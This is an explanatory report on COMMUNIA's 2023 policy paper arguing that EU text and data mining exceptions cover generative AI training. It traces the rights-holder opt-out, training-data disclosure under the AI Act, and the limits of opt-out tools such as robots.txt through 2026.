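# COMMUNIA's 2023 policy paper on training generative AI with copyrighted works

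## EU copyright law and AI training before April 2023

In April 2023 the COMMUNIA Association, a European group that campaigns for the public domain, published *Policy paper #15 on using copyrighted works for teaching the machine*. The association argues that European Union law already allows developers to train generative AI, which produces text or images, on copyrighted works, because the EU adopted exceptions for text and data mining (TDM) in 2019. It wants the EU to keep those exceptions and copyright owners' right to opt out of commercial mining, and to make developers disclose their training data. COMMUNIA left the question of whether a model's output infringes copyright for a later paper, as it explained in its 26 April announcement, *Using Copyrighted Works for Teaching the Machine* (2023).

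COMMUNIA began as a research network on the digital public domain, with European Commission funding. The Nexa Center, the Turin research centre that coordinated the network, says it ran from September 2007 to February 2011. About fifty research, library and advocacy institutions took part, and some of them carried on as an association when the funding ended, as Ermert and New (2011) reported in *New Brussels Lobbying Group Communia Works For A Stronger Public Domain*. The association launched in a Brussels café on 16 June 2011, according to its own notice (2011). Its members are activists, researchers and practitioners from universities and civil society groups in the EU and the United States. Its institutional members include Creative Commons, which publishes standard licences for sharing works, and the Open Knowledge Foundation. COMMUNIA says that Arcadia, a charitable fund, pays for part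 of its work.

COMMUNIA defines the public domain more broadly than most people do. Its definition includes the freedoms that open licences and copyright exceptions create, as well as works whose copyright has expired or that never had any, so a rule on data mining falls within its mission. It does not want to abolish copyright, but at its launch it proposed that only registered works should enjoy full protection. In a position paper on the coming EU copyright reform, COMMUNIA (2015) asked for clear rules letting researchers analyse all the information available to them ("the right to read is the right to mine"), and for an open, flexible exception that could cover new technologies.

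Paul Keller, a founding member of COMMUNIA and its president, directed the advocacy of both COMMUNIA and Europeana, the EU's digital heritage platform, on the copyright reform from 2015 to 2019. On his profile page, Open Future, the think tank where he is director of policy, credits him with improving the provisions on the public domain, out-of-commerce works and online platforms, but does not include text and data mining among its examples. In its 2023 paper, COMMUNIA attributes the wider mining exception jointly to researchers, research organisations, open access advocates and technology companies, so it was probably one of many advocates for the provision that matters most to its later argument.

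### Why training raises a copyright question

Before training a model, a developer downloads texts or images, cleans them and converts them to a common format, making copies in the process. A 2001 EU directive, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*, gives the rightholder (the person or company that owns the copyright, who may not be the creator) control over "temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form". The threshold for protection is low, and Margoni and Kretschmer (2021), in *A deeper look into the EU Text and Data Mining exceptions*, cite a ruling on a passage of eleven consecutive words. A separate EU right lets the maker of a database stop others from extracting its contents, even if the database shows no originality.

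Anyone may use bare facts, and the 2001 directive exempts some temporary copies made during a technical process. Some scholars went further, arguing that copying a work to analyse it should not count as reproduction because nobody is exploiting "the work as the work". Margoni and Kretschmer hold that extracting information from a protected work should need no exception. EU legislators preferred legal certainty and assumed that an exception was needed. A developer in the EU whose copies fall outside the temporary-copy exemption therefore needs either the rightholder's permission or another exception that covers the copying.

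Those exceptions form a closed list, which courts read narrowly. In the United States, a defendant can instead plead fair use, a general defence that judges apply case by case. This lets a court excuse a kind of copying that no legislator had thought of, but a developer may find out whether its copying is lawful only after being sued. The Wolters Kluwer article treated commercial mining in the United States as fair use already, and concluded that Europe might have been better off with no mining exceptions at all. By February 2023 that comparison looked less secure, because American courts had yet to decide whether fair use extends to training generative models.

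### What Articles 3 and 4 allow

The EU's 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market (Directive (EU) 2019/790, the CDSM Directive) added two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM). Article 2(2) defines TDM as "any automated analytical technique" that examines digital text and data to produce information such as "patterns, trends and correlations". The definition doesn't mention machine learning or AI, but Margoni and Kretschmer read it as covering most current and future machine learning. They regard this breadth as a defect because it makes a whole field of technology depend on a narrow exception.

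| Condition | Article 3 exception | Article 4 exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may mine | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Access to the works | Lawful | Lawful |
| Keeping copies | For scientific research, including checking results, with appropriate security | As long as the mining requires |
| Contract terms that forbid mining | Unenforceable | Can bar it |
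| Opt-out for rightholders | None | Yes |

Under Article 3, a research organisation is a university, an institute or another body whose main goal is research, or education that includes research. It must also be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or serve a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A body does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and can get preferential access to its results. A university may still use a company's tools for text and data mining in a public-private partnership. Article 3 also covers cultural heritage institutions, which are publicly accessible libraries and museums, archives, and film or audio heritage institutions. An ordinary AI company belongs to neither group and has to rely on Article 4.

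Access to a work is lawful if it comes through a subscription or an open access licence, or if the work is freely available online. The last of these matters most for AI developers, because it means both exceptions can cover the openly readable web. They don't cover works behind a paywall that the developer has no right to pass.

The two articles differ on contracts. Article 7 makes any contract term that conflicts with Article 3 unenforceable, but it does not cover Article 4. A scientific publisher therefore cannot use its subscription terms to stop a university from mining the journals the university pays for, but it can stop a pharmaceutical company with the same subscription. The publisher may restrict researchers only to protect the security and integrity of its servers, for instance by checking users' identities, and only as far as that aim requires.

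Article 4(3) contains the opt-out, or rights reservation. The exception applies only where the rightholder has not "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content publicly available online. Recital 18, part of the explanatory preamble, is stricter about online content and treats machine-readable means as the only appropriate ones, including metadata and the "terms and conditions of a website or a service". Terms and conditions are usually prose for human readers, and the directive names no technical standard for reservations that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, could find and follow. The Wolters Kluwer article assumed that rightholders would use something like robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages crawlers should not visit. For works that are not public online, a contract or a unilateral declaration can be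 enough.

Both articles exempt only copying and extraction, so they give nobody a right to publish the works they have mined. Both are subject to the three-step test, which allows exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. Neither article provides for payment. According to the preamble, member states should not compensate rightholders for mining, because an exception confined to scientific research does them minimal harm. That reasoning fits Article 3 but hardly applies to commercial mining under Article 4.

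A company developing AI in the EU needs authorisation to mine a work only if the rightholder has reserved that right. Margoni and Kretschmer overstate the rule when they write that everyone outside research and heritage institutions must obtain authorisation to develop AI in the EU.

### How Article 4 came into the directive

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* of 14 September 2016 contained a single text and data mining exception, for research organisations. The Commission had considered an exception open to everybody but rejected it, judging it more proportionate to let a restricted group of beneficiaries mine for research, including research for commercial purposes.

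According to the Wolters Kluwer article, the Dutch delegation proposed the wider exception in the Council, where national governments negotiate. It appears as Article 3a in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, a note of 13 December 2017 that also extended the research exception to heritage institutions. Article 3a was optional for member states, covered only temporary copies, and did not apply where a rightholder had expressly reserved the use. The Council presented it as a way to cover cases where copying online content might not meet every condition of the older rule on temporary copies. A Council note of April 2018 recorded that most delegations wanted such an exception, though some thought it too broad.

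In Parliament, *Draft compromise amendments on Text and data mining* (2018), dated 24 May, likewise allowed mining only if the rightholder had not reserved it "in a machine readable format". The next day, the member states' ambassadors agreed on the Council's text, which included the optional exception. EARE (2018), an alliance lobbying for research access, welcomed an exception for all users at a time when the EU was investing heavily in AI. It objected to the reservation clause because rightholders could use it to block mining unilaterally. IFLA's summary for libraries, *The European Parliament's position on the Digital Single Market Directive* (2018), explains that Parliament's position of 12 September 2018 kept the wider exception optional for member states.

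The exception became mandatory only in the closing negotiations between the EU institutions. *Text and Data Mining*, a page on COMMUNIA's campaign site, followed those negotiations draft by draft. Agence Europe's *Last-minute agreement on the copyright reform* reported a provisional deal on the evening of 13 February 2019, after about twenty hours of talks over three days. The final Article 4 also omits the word "temporary" and lets miners keep copies for as long as the mining requires. Both changes matter to AI developers, who store the collections they build for training and would have faced different rules from one country to the next under an optional exception.

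Margoni and Kretschmer call Article 4 a "last minute addition". The Council's papers show at least fourteen months of discussion before the deal, so the phrase describes the decision to make the exception mandatory better than the exception itself. It is less clear how far the negotiators had AI in mind. COMMUNIA cites a summary in which Parliament linked Article 4 to "the development of data analytics and artificial intelligence", but Parliament published it after the directive's adoption. The Wolters Kluwer article gives translation and speech recognition as examples of AI that depends on mining. It also mentions the Next Rembrandt, a computer-made portrait based on an analysis of Rembrandt's paintings. The idea of mining art to make new art therefore already existed, though this example used paintings that were out of copyright.

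### Early 2023

OpenAI opened its image generator DALL-E 2 to the public in July 2022. By the following spring, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, were also in wide use. In *Protecting creatives or impeding progress?*, published on 20 February, Keller (2023) counted at least three lawsuits alleging that training on publicly available works infringes copyright. Two were in the United States and one in the United Kingdom, and all three named Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. Under pressure from rightholders, the British government had just dropped a planned copyright exception for commercial text and data mining. Artists' associations wanted the EU's proposed AI Act to require artists' explicit consent before anyone trained AI on their work.

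Keller thought they were mistaken about what they needed. He argued that the definition of TDM "clearly covers" machine learning, so Articles 3 and 4 already govern training. He suggested this clarity was probably why nobody had yet sued in the EU. He assumed trained models contain no copies of the works they were trained on. In a footnote, he acknowledged studies showing that image models sometimes memorise works, but set these cases aside as an "extreme outlier".

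Much of the article is about what creators could do with the opt-out. A single illustrator who reserves her rights has little leverage over a company that trains on the whole internet, so Keller urged creators to organise and bargain together. He expected this to lead to something like a right to a share of the revenue from trained models. He conceded that many campaigners for access to knowledge saw Article 4 as a defeat because it fell short of the principle that the right to read is the right to mine. He defended it as a better kind of copyright that protects only those who signal that they want protection and leaves other work open to use. This is close to the registration requirement that COMMUNIA had favoured since 2011.

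COMMUNIA's paper, published two months later, repeats several of Keller's sentences almost word for word, including the claim that training is "exactly the type of use that was foreseen" when the exception was drafted. The second of COMMUNIA's two recommendations, that developers disclose their training data, was not in his article.

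## April 2023: what the paper argues

The paper covers only the works that developers put into a model, and only EU law. An endnote leaves COMMUNIA and its members free to take a different view of other jurisdictions. COMMUNIA addressed outputs later in *Policy paper #22 against new exclusive rights for AI-generated outputs*, which also explains when a person has enough control over an AI-generated work to own copyright in it.

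Before discussing the law, the association also acknowledged that people worry about creators' livelihoods, the effect of untrustworthy output on social cohesion, and the concentration of resources in a few technology companies. But it wrote that "copyright is not designed to address all of them" and would often be a poor remedy for the underlying complaint. It did not suggest which other laws might do better. The paper contains little about the income of, for example, an illustrator who fears losing commissions to an image generator, apart from her option to refuse or sell a licence.

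### Two assumptions about the technology

COMMUNIA assumes that developers need very large amounts of text, images and other material to train a generative model, and that copyright protects much of this material but far from all of it. Needing so much material makes permission hard to get. Institutions that digitise whole collections already struggle to clear rights because many owners never managed their rights or have stopped doing so, and training on the open internet involves far more owners. Vesala (2023), writing a month earlier on EU copyright and antitrust law, likewise thought it unfeasible to get licences from everyone. Vesala also warned that some AI applications can weaken creators' incentives, a point COMMUNIA's legal argument does not use.

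COMMUNIA also assumes that the finished model contains no copies of the works. It presents this as its "understanding of the technology", but states without qualification that copies are "in no way stored" in the model or in its weights, the numerical values that a model learns during training. Keller had been more careful two months earlier, acknowledging in a footnote that image models sometimes memorise works. Keller and Warso (2023) made the same assumption that September in *Defining best practices for opting out of ML training*, a policy brief for Open Future, but they cited evidence of memorisation, which they thought happened only in edge cases that developers do not intend.

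Articles 3 and 4 permit people to copy works in order to mine them. If the assumption is wrong and training leaves a recognisable copy of a poem in the weights, that copy remains after the mining is finished, and a developer who offers the model for download also shares the poem. The exceptions do not clearly permit keeping the copy or sharing it. In November 2025 a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that song lyrics a model had memorised and reproduced were infringing copies, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In *Update on AI & Copyright?* (2026), the German digital industry association Bitkom still rejects the idea that models store copies.

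### Does mining include training?

COMMUNIA's central legal claim is that training a model is a form of text and data mining (TDM). If so, a developer's copies are lawful whenever they meet the conditions of Article 3 or Article 4, and Europeans do not have to wait for court rulings like those on fair use in the United States.

The directive's wording is the best support for this. Its definition of TDM lists correlations among the things that mining may look for, and machine learning relies heavily on correlations between features of the training data. Margoni and Kretschmer had read the definition just as broadly in 2021, though with regret. By 2025 the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais considered it "mostly settled" that the definition covers training, including that of generative models. *Generative AI, copyright and the AI Act* (Quintais, 2025) left open whether it covers every act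 of copying involved in building a generative model.

COMMUNIA also claims that the fight over the exceptions "has always been about the ML revolution". Its evidence for this is weaker. Parliament's after-the-fact summary mentions AI in general but not machines that write or draw. The paper also cites a statement by 24 stakeholders on "the foundational role that TDM plays in Artificial Intelligence", but attaches it to a sentence about Article 3, the exception for researchers. The statement is evidence of what campaigners wanted legislators to understand, so it cannot show what the legislators had in mind when they voted.

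People who took part remember the episode differently. The European Alliance for Research Excellence (EARE), a research-access alliance that had campaigned for a broad exception, called the result "future-proof" and described TDM as a building block of machine learning in its July 2023 open letter, *Data and Artificial Intelligence*. The Society of Audiovisual Authors, the umbrella body for societies that collect royalties for screenwriters and directors, disagreed that October. It wrote in *Artificial intelligence must serve society and enhance human creativity* (2023) that some scientists may have foreseen generative AI, but that the technology was not part of the political debate. Both accounts could be accurate, because a negotiator in 2018 could easily have had translation software in mind and never thought about a program that writes film scripts.

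### The Commission's reply

COMMUNIA's most recent evidence was a written question about AI-generated art that Emmanuel Maurel, a French member of the European Parliament, put to the European Commission on 15 February 2023. He complained that a French publisher had used Midjourney for the cover of a novel by Veronica Roth, and that the San Francisco Ballet's posters for *The Nutcracker* had used European works without permission. He thought the 2019 directive did not deal with the problem. Maurel (2023), in *Works of art generated by artificial intelligence and artists' rights*, asked how the Commission planned to regulate a use of AI "which harms artists and rights holders". He did not ask what TDM means or which steps of training it includes.

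Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, answered on 31 March. In the key sentence, which Bitkom quotes, he described the exceptions as balancing the protection of rightholders, including artists, against "the facilitation of TDM, including by AI developers". He also repeated the directive's broad definition of TDM. Le Meur (2023) pointed this out on 12 April to a group drafting a technical standard for reservations, and concluded that the Commission clearly placed AI developers' use of web content under Articles 3 and 4. The Society of Audiovisual Authors, which wanted the opposite result, read the answer the same way and called it an obstacle to the healthy development of both AI and the creative sector.

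COMMUNIA was probably right about what Breton meant, since Maurel had named three image generators and Breton replied by pointing to the text and data mining exceptions. However, the sentence in his written answer would still be true if AI developers could mine works for some purposes but not to train an image generator. A commissioner's answer also doesn't bind any court, and the Court of Justice of the EU decides what a directive means.

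COMMUNIA read more into Breton's reply than was there. The claim that training is exactly what the drafters foresaw comes from Keller's February article, published five weeks before the reply. COMMUNIA added that the Commission had "recently" confirmed it. Breton's sentence is about how the exceptions work in 2023, so it doesn't support a claim about what their drafters expected. In September Keller and Warso wrote, more accurately, that their reading "aligns with the position of the European Commission". In a letter of 27 October 2025, the Commission still called the exceptions a balanced framework and described the opt-out as a way for rightholders to regain control.

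### From analysing novels to writing them

Even if training is text and data mining, it does not automatically follow that a company may mine novels to build a machine that writes novels. The definition concerns analysis aimed at information. A company training a text generator does analyse novels, and the weights record correlations between words, but the company wants those correlations only to produce more text.

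COMMUNIA has a decent answer to this, though it does not state it explicitly. The definition does not limit what miners do with their results, and Article 4 permits mining for any purpose. If the machine's output is too close to an existing novel, the novelist can sue over it.

The answer is weaker under the three-step test, which forbids exceptions that conflict with a work's normal exploitation. Thousands of cheap machine-written romances could cut a novelist's sales even if none copied a line of hers, and she would have no output to sue over. A judge applying the test to training might well consider those lost sales. COMMUNIA never mentions the test and, because it leaves outputs aside, doesn't address this kind of harm. The Society of Audiovisual Authors relied heavily on the test, arguing that generative AI competes unfairly with the works it was trained on and that an exception without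 payment harms their authors.

### The case for the opt-out

COMMUNIA thinks Article 4 serves both rightholders who want to control how others use their works and those who don't. Those who want control can reserve their rights to keep a work out of training or to negotiate a licence, either alone or through a collective body.

The more original argument concerns works whose rights nobody actively manages, which COMMUNIA describes as "a significant amount of works". The person who wrote an old blog may have forgotten it, may have died, or may never answer email. If developers needed permission first, they could not use these works, because nobody would be there to give it. COMMUNIA therefore wants "permissionless use" to remain the default. It gives no figure for the share of unmanaged works, and neither did Keller and Warso when they later called them the "vast majority" of copyrighted material.

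A hypothetical set of 1,000 works illustrates the difference. Nobody manages the rights in 600 of them. Rightholders manage the other 400 and have reserved their rights in 100 of those.

| Works in the invented example | Under an opt-out | Under an opt-in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 unmanaged | 600 usable without permission | None usable |
| 300 managed, not reserved | 300 usable without permission | Up to 300, if the rightholders agree |
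| 100 managed and reserved | Usable only with permission | Up to 100, if the rightholders agree |
| Total | 900 usable without permission | At most 400, all with permission |

The opt-out leads by 500 works. The lead always equals the number of unmanaged works minus the number of reserved ones, here 600 minus 100. If rightholders reserved all 400 managed works, the lead would shrink to 200. COMMUNIA's argument is therefore strong if most of the web is unmanaged, and weakens as more rightholders opt out.

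The example also shows a tension between the two halves of the defence. A developer who can already use 900 works for free has little reason to pay much for the other 100, unless they are unusually good or unlike anything else in the collection. The more works the opt-out leaves free to use, the less bargaining power creators gain by reserving theirs. Under an opt-in, the same developer would have to negotiate before using any work. COMMUNIA mentions collective licensing, which would help, but does not discuss how much leverage creators would have.

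A failure to opt out is also ambiguous, because the owners of the 300 managed but unreserved works may be happy for developers to use them or may never have heard of Article 4. COMMUNIA's division leaves out people who want control but don't know how to claim it. Keller and Warso acknowledged that few creators knew what was happening in early 2021, when developers were choosing the data for the models that became famous in the summer of 2022. They estimated that up to a year and a half passes between choosing data and releasing a model, and noted that a trained model cannot easily unlearn a particular work. Opting out in 2023 therefore had no effect on the models already on sale.

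Besides an opt-in or an opt-out, legislators could choose a statutory licence of the kind Quintais discusses among proposals for reform, which would let developers use all 1,000 works but require them to pay. This would address COMMUNIA's main objection to an opt-in, that it would make the unmanaged works unavailable, although someone would have to decide who receives the money for those works.

COMMUNIA's Recommendation 1 is that the EU "must maintain the exceptions for text and data mining" in Articles 3 and 4 and keep the existing opt-out for commercial uses, which it says strikes a balance between machine learning developers and creators. The association ties its recommendations to two older ones. Its Policy Recommendation #2 would reserve full copyright protection for works that their authors have registered. The Society of Audiovisual Authors points out that the law prohibits making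 copyright depend on registration. An opt-out has a similar effect, but only for commercial mining, which authors must act to control.

### A laboratory and a company

COMMUNIA sums up the law by saying that researchers at universities and heritage institutions may train on every work they can lawfully access, "e.g. the entire public Internet". This summary omits the condition that the training be for scientific research, which COMMUNIA states a few lines earlier. Three cases show how differently the rules treat a university laboratory doing research and a company building a commercial model.

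| Material | University laboratory | Company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article free to read online, with a valid machine-readable reservation | May mine it | Needs permission |
| Forum post free to read online, unmanaged and not reserved | May mine it | May mine it |
| Book behind a paywall | May mine it once the university has lawful access, even if the contract forbids mining | Needs lawful access, and permission if the rightholder has reserved mining or the contract forbids it |

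The forum post is the case COMMUNIA cares about most, and the only one in which the company is as free as the laboratory to use the work. But if the site's terms and conditions include a reservation of rights, the company has to work out whether the forum's operator, who may own none of the posts, was entitled to make it.

A developer has to make these checks for every work it mines, and *Copyright in Generative Deep Learning* (2021) raised the concern that this might discourage developers from training generative models. One person can check 1,000 works in an afternoon, but only software can check billions, so reservations have to be machine-readable.

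Whether anyone may mine the book depends on what counts as lawful access. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) interprets the term so loosely that researchers could use a pirated copy that anyone can download freely, which means the word "lawful" would exclude very little.

### Standards and disclosure

COMMUNIA wanted the European Commission to play "an active role in defining technical standards" for machine-readable reservations, to give everybody more certainty. The request appears in the body of the paper but in neither recommendation. This is odd, because COMMUNIA also says the opt-out increases legal certainty for all parties. The opt-out could hardly do that in 2023, when there was no generally recognised way for creators to express a reservation or for developers to detect one. Keller and Warso explained that the task should fall to the Commission because it is responsible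 for implementing the directive and had enough credibility to tell both sides which of the competing methods counted.

In Recommendation 2, COMMUNIA asks EU legislators for "a robust general transparency requirement for developers of generative AI models". It argues that creators need to know whether and how developers use their works as training data so that they can make "an informed choice" about opting out by reserving their rights. The association links this to its Policy Recommendation #16, that creators should have the right to know their audience. It also wants the requirement to let anyone verify that developers follow the law, and considers disclosure to be in the public interest for reasons beyond copyright.

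The first recommendation relies on this second one more than their wording suggests. COMMUNIA writes as if the opt-out model already "establishes a balance", but then calls greater transparency essential for the approach to work in practice. Without disclosure, the owner of one of the 100 reserved works in the example cannot tell whether a company left it out or used it anyway, and a company that ignores reservations runs little risk. The balance therefore depends on a disclosure rule that did not exist in April 2023. In a later post, COMMUNIA conceded that a rightholder has "no real way" to check whether an opt-out has worked.

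Disclosure would also come too late for part of its stated purpose. If a company publishes its sources when it releases a model, a creator who reserved her rights can find out whether the company complied. But a creator who had not reserved them learns that her work is in the model only after it has become very hard to remove, so she can make an informed choice only about the next model.

COMMUNIA wants developers to disclose their use of "all materials", but in "a reasonable and proportionate manner" that avoids an "undue burden". How much these aims conflict depends on what developers have to list. They cannot list every work with its owner's name, because many owners cannot be reached, as COMMUNIA itself argues in opposing an opt-in. A list of web addresses avoids that problem, since a developer can record where it found a page without knowing who wrote it. A list of websites would be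 shorter, but it would not tell an illustrator whether the developer had taken her drawings from a large image-sharing site or only other people's.

The paper does not specify how detailed the disclosure should be. The Society of Audiovisual Authors wanted a comprehensive, up-to-date list of the protected works used in training. Bitkom replied to similar demands in 2026 that developers cannot itemise some third-party datasets and that fuller disclosure could expose trade secrets. COMMUNIA's wording is compatible with either position, but the purpose of the disclosure is harder to reconcile with Bitkom's, because creators can check whether their reservations were respected only if the disclosure identifies individual works or pages.

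## 2023 to 2026: the requests for disclosure and a workable opt-out

Less than two months after COMMUNIA's paper, the European Parliament voted to add a disclosure duty to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 28b of Parliament's draft would have required developers of generative models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. Keller and Warso noted that neither the Commission's original proposal nor the member states' position contained such a duty.

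The draft was narrower than COMMUNIA's request that developers disclose all their training materials. It would also have been harder to follow, because to pick out the copyrighted works, a developer would have to judge whether each is original enough for protection and whether that protection has expired. COMMUNIA objected in a mid-2023 post that developers should not be expected to know which materials are copyrightable. They also could not name the author, owner or even title of most protected works, because nobody has published that information. COMMUNIA did not accept these difficulties as a reason for secrecy. It named OpenAI as a developer that disclosed nothing about its training data, and argued that such companies should at least have to show that they had not used works whose owners had opted out.

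No summary could show that, because someone would have to compare the whole collection with everyone's reservations. The post mentions that developers might deposit their data with a trust so that others could check it, but COMMUNIA dropped the idea from its more detailed requests that autumn.

### From all materials to a list of sources

On 23 October 2023, the day before a key negotiating session on the AI Act, COMMUNIA, Creative Commons and other civil society groups published the *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023). They supported more openness about all training data, but thought developers should not have to "literally list out every item". They considered such a list impractical, and unnecessary for checking whether developers respect opt-outs. They also wanted lighter duties for small companies, non-commercial developers and open-source projects, because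 they feared heavy ones would leave AI to a few large firms.

After the session, COMMUNIA proposed replacing the "sufficiently detailed summary" with more specific disclosures. Developers would explain their copyright compliance policy, list the websites and other sources they had copied from, and list the machine-readable opt-out protocols they had followed.

COMMUNIA's claim that an itemised list would not help in checking opt-outs is only partly right, because the detail creators need depends on how they opt out. If a newspaper barred a crawler from its whole site in January and the developer lists the site among its sources for March, the newspaper can see that something went wrong without a list of articles. But a list of sites is of little use to an illustrator who has reserved her rights in a single drawing.

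### What the AI Act requires

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. Its copyright duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Article 53(1)(c) requires a provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the CDSM Directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Article 53(1)(d) requires the provider to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training (the training-data summary).

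Recital 105 restates the opt-out rule of Article 4. Recital 106 extends the compliance duty to models trained outside the EU, so that no provider gains an advantage from lower copyright standards elsewhere. Senftleben (2025) warned in *The TDM Opt-Out in the EU* that if other countries copied this rule and applied it strictly, developers might have to train a separate model for each territory.

COMMUNIA got the scope it wanted, because the summary covers all training content and not only copyrighted works. According to Open Future's *Towards Robust Training Data Transparency* (2024), copyright holders had demanded the duty and legislators then widened it. The summary's purpose, under the preamble, is to help anyone with a legitimate interest exercise their rights, which can include privacy and freedom from discrimination. But legislators kept the vague phrase "sufficiently detailed" and left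 its meaning to a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. COMMUNIA had wanted such a body to settle the level of detail, so it had another chance to influence the result.

In a September 2024 submission, COMMUNIA asked for a list of the main datasets, the period in which the developer collected each source, and "a weighted list of the top domains" for scraped data. It also argued that trade secrets should not excuse a provider from disclosing this basic information.

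The template the Commission published on 24 July 2025 comes fairly close to this. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) lists the template's contents. Providers describe their public and private datasets and name the large public ones. For scraped data, they give the names of their crawlers, the collection period, the type of content and the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

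The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before the duties took effect, so in December 2026 older models may still have no summary.

Alongside the template, providers can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 to show compliance. Its copyright chapter partly meets COMMUNIA's third request, since signatories promise to publish information about their crawlers and the measures they use to respect opt-outs. Most large developers signed. Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025) names Meta and xAI as exceptions, but the AI Act still binds both companies.

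### What a photographer can find out

A photographer might have 300 pictures on her own small website, some of which magazines have republished online. If a large AI company has scraped two million domains, its summary lists 200,000 of them. Hers will almost certainly be missing if the ranking reflects how much content the company took from each domain. A small company that scraped as many domains would list only 1,000, the most that any small company has to list once it has scraped over 20,000.

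She can still search her server's logs for visits from the company's crawlers, which the summary names, and compare the dates with the date of her opt-out. If the summary names a public image dataset, she can look for her pictures there. She can also ask the company about her domain. The Commission recommends that providers answer such questions, but they don't have to. If a magazine is on the list, she knows that the company scraped it, but not whether it took her pictures.

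An itemised list of web addresses would show which of the 300 pictures the company copied from her site. If she had reserved her rights, she would have evidence for a claim. The list would help less with the magazines' copies, because she would need to know their addresses or search the list by image.

Bruegel sees a practical reason for leaving out small publishers, since negotiating a licence with them may cost more than the licence is worth. That makes sense if disclosure is meant to promote licensing, but it doesn't help a photographer who wants to know whether a company respected her opt-out.

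### The dispute over an itemised list

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. According to its preamble, transparency must include "an itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content used for training". The less demanding operative paragraphs call for source documentation, which providers could give to a trusted intermediary such as the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), and for a better template. If a provider did not meet the transparency requirements, courts would presume that it had used a rightholder's work unless it proved otherwise.

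COMMUNIA had urged the Parliament's legal affairs committee in January to reject the draft. COMMUNIA's *INI on copyright and generative AI* calls the proposed disclosure rules "unimplementable" because the datasets are too large and varied to list every protected work in them. COMMUNIA also objects to detailed records of what an AI system retrieves while answering users' questions, because it thinks they would endanger privacy without a clear public benefit. It found the presumption more reasonable after the drafters let providers rebut it.

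COMMUNIA has the better argument about the list as the Parliament describes it, because that list, like the draft Article 28b of 2023, would require a developer to decide which items copyright protects. The objection is much weaker against a list of the web addresses from which a developer downloaded its files. Developers could compile that list without deciding what is protected, and they already share image datasets in that form. The list would still have gaps wherever the developer had bought data from someone else.

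Trade secrets are another obstacle to disclosure. The Parliament denies that merely identifying other people's content can reveal a trade secret, while the Commission designed its template to protect such secrets. An intermediary could ease this conflict by receiving the full list in confidence and telling rightholders which of their own works are on it. In its reply to the resolution, the Commission promised to monitor the template and explore other ways to inform rightholders, but did not commit to an itemised list.

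### Why robots.txt is a blunt tool

Disclosure helps only creators who have a usable way to opt out. The oldest candidate is robots.txt, a file dating from 1994 that a site's owner places at the top level of the site. Each entry applies either to one named crawler or to all of them. A compliant crawler reads the file first and skips the listed pages, but the file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it.

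The instructions cover whether a crawler may visit a page, not how a company later uses the content. If a company uses one crawler for both its search engine and its training data, the photographer cannot refuse training without risking her place in the search results. If she blocks crawlers by name, she has to keep up with new ones. OpenAI explained in August 2023 how to block its crawler, GPTBot, but an entry for GPTBot does not block other companies' crawlers. She also needs control of the site, which she lacks if she shows her work on a large platform. COMMUNIA had recommended a protocol of this kind when member states were writing the directive into national law, but by mid-2023 it acknowledged that the protocol had significant limitations for AI training.

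The alternative is to attach the opt-out to the work. The IPTC, a standards body for the news media, has added a data mining field to the metadata embedded in photo files. C2PA, a standard for recording where media files come from, lets a creator allow, prohibit or restrict data mining, AI training and generative AI training separately. Metadata travels with a file, but software often strips it out. Fingerprinting avoids this by computing a code from the picture itself, and a developer can look up that code in a registry.

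| Method | Who can use it | What happens when a magazine republishes the photograph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| robots.txt | Whoever controls the website | The magazine's file applies to the copy |
| TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), a reservation flag for websites | Whoever controls the website | The magazine's settings apply to the copy |
| IPTC or C2PA metadata | Whoever prepares the image file | The opt-out survives unless software removes it |
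| Fingerprint in a registry | Whoever registers the photograph | The code should still match, even after small edits |

None of these methods reliably proves that the person opting out owns the work. Keller and Warso pointed out in 2023 that somebody could opt out works that belong to another creator, or works that anyone is free to use.

### Looking for protocols that everyone accepts

Keller and Warso judged the opt-out "largely ineffective" in September 2023. They found commitments from only a few companies, including OpenAI and Stability AI. They proposed that the Commission publish a list of every free, publicly documented opt-out protocol. Services could then combine the signals for developers until an independent standard replaced the list. They warned that without quick action, legislators would probably reopen the copyright rules themselves. COMMUNIA posted Keller and Warso's appeal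 on its site and linked it to the April paper.

A year later, in a September 2024 submission, COMMUNIA asked for a more selective opt-out, with a few standard identifiers, a shared vocabulary that could distinguish generative AI from other text and data mining, and a public registry. Developers would also announce a cut-off date for each model. If an owner opted out after that date, developers would remove the work from their datasets but would not have to make the finished model unlearn it. COMMUNIA based this on its 2023 paper's assumption that models store no copies.

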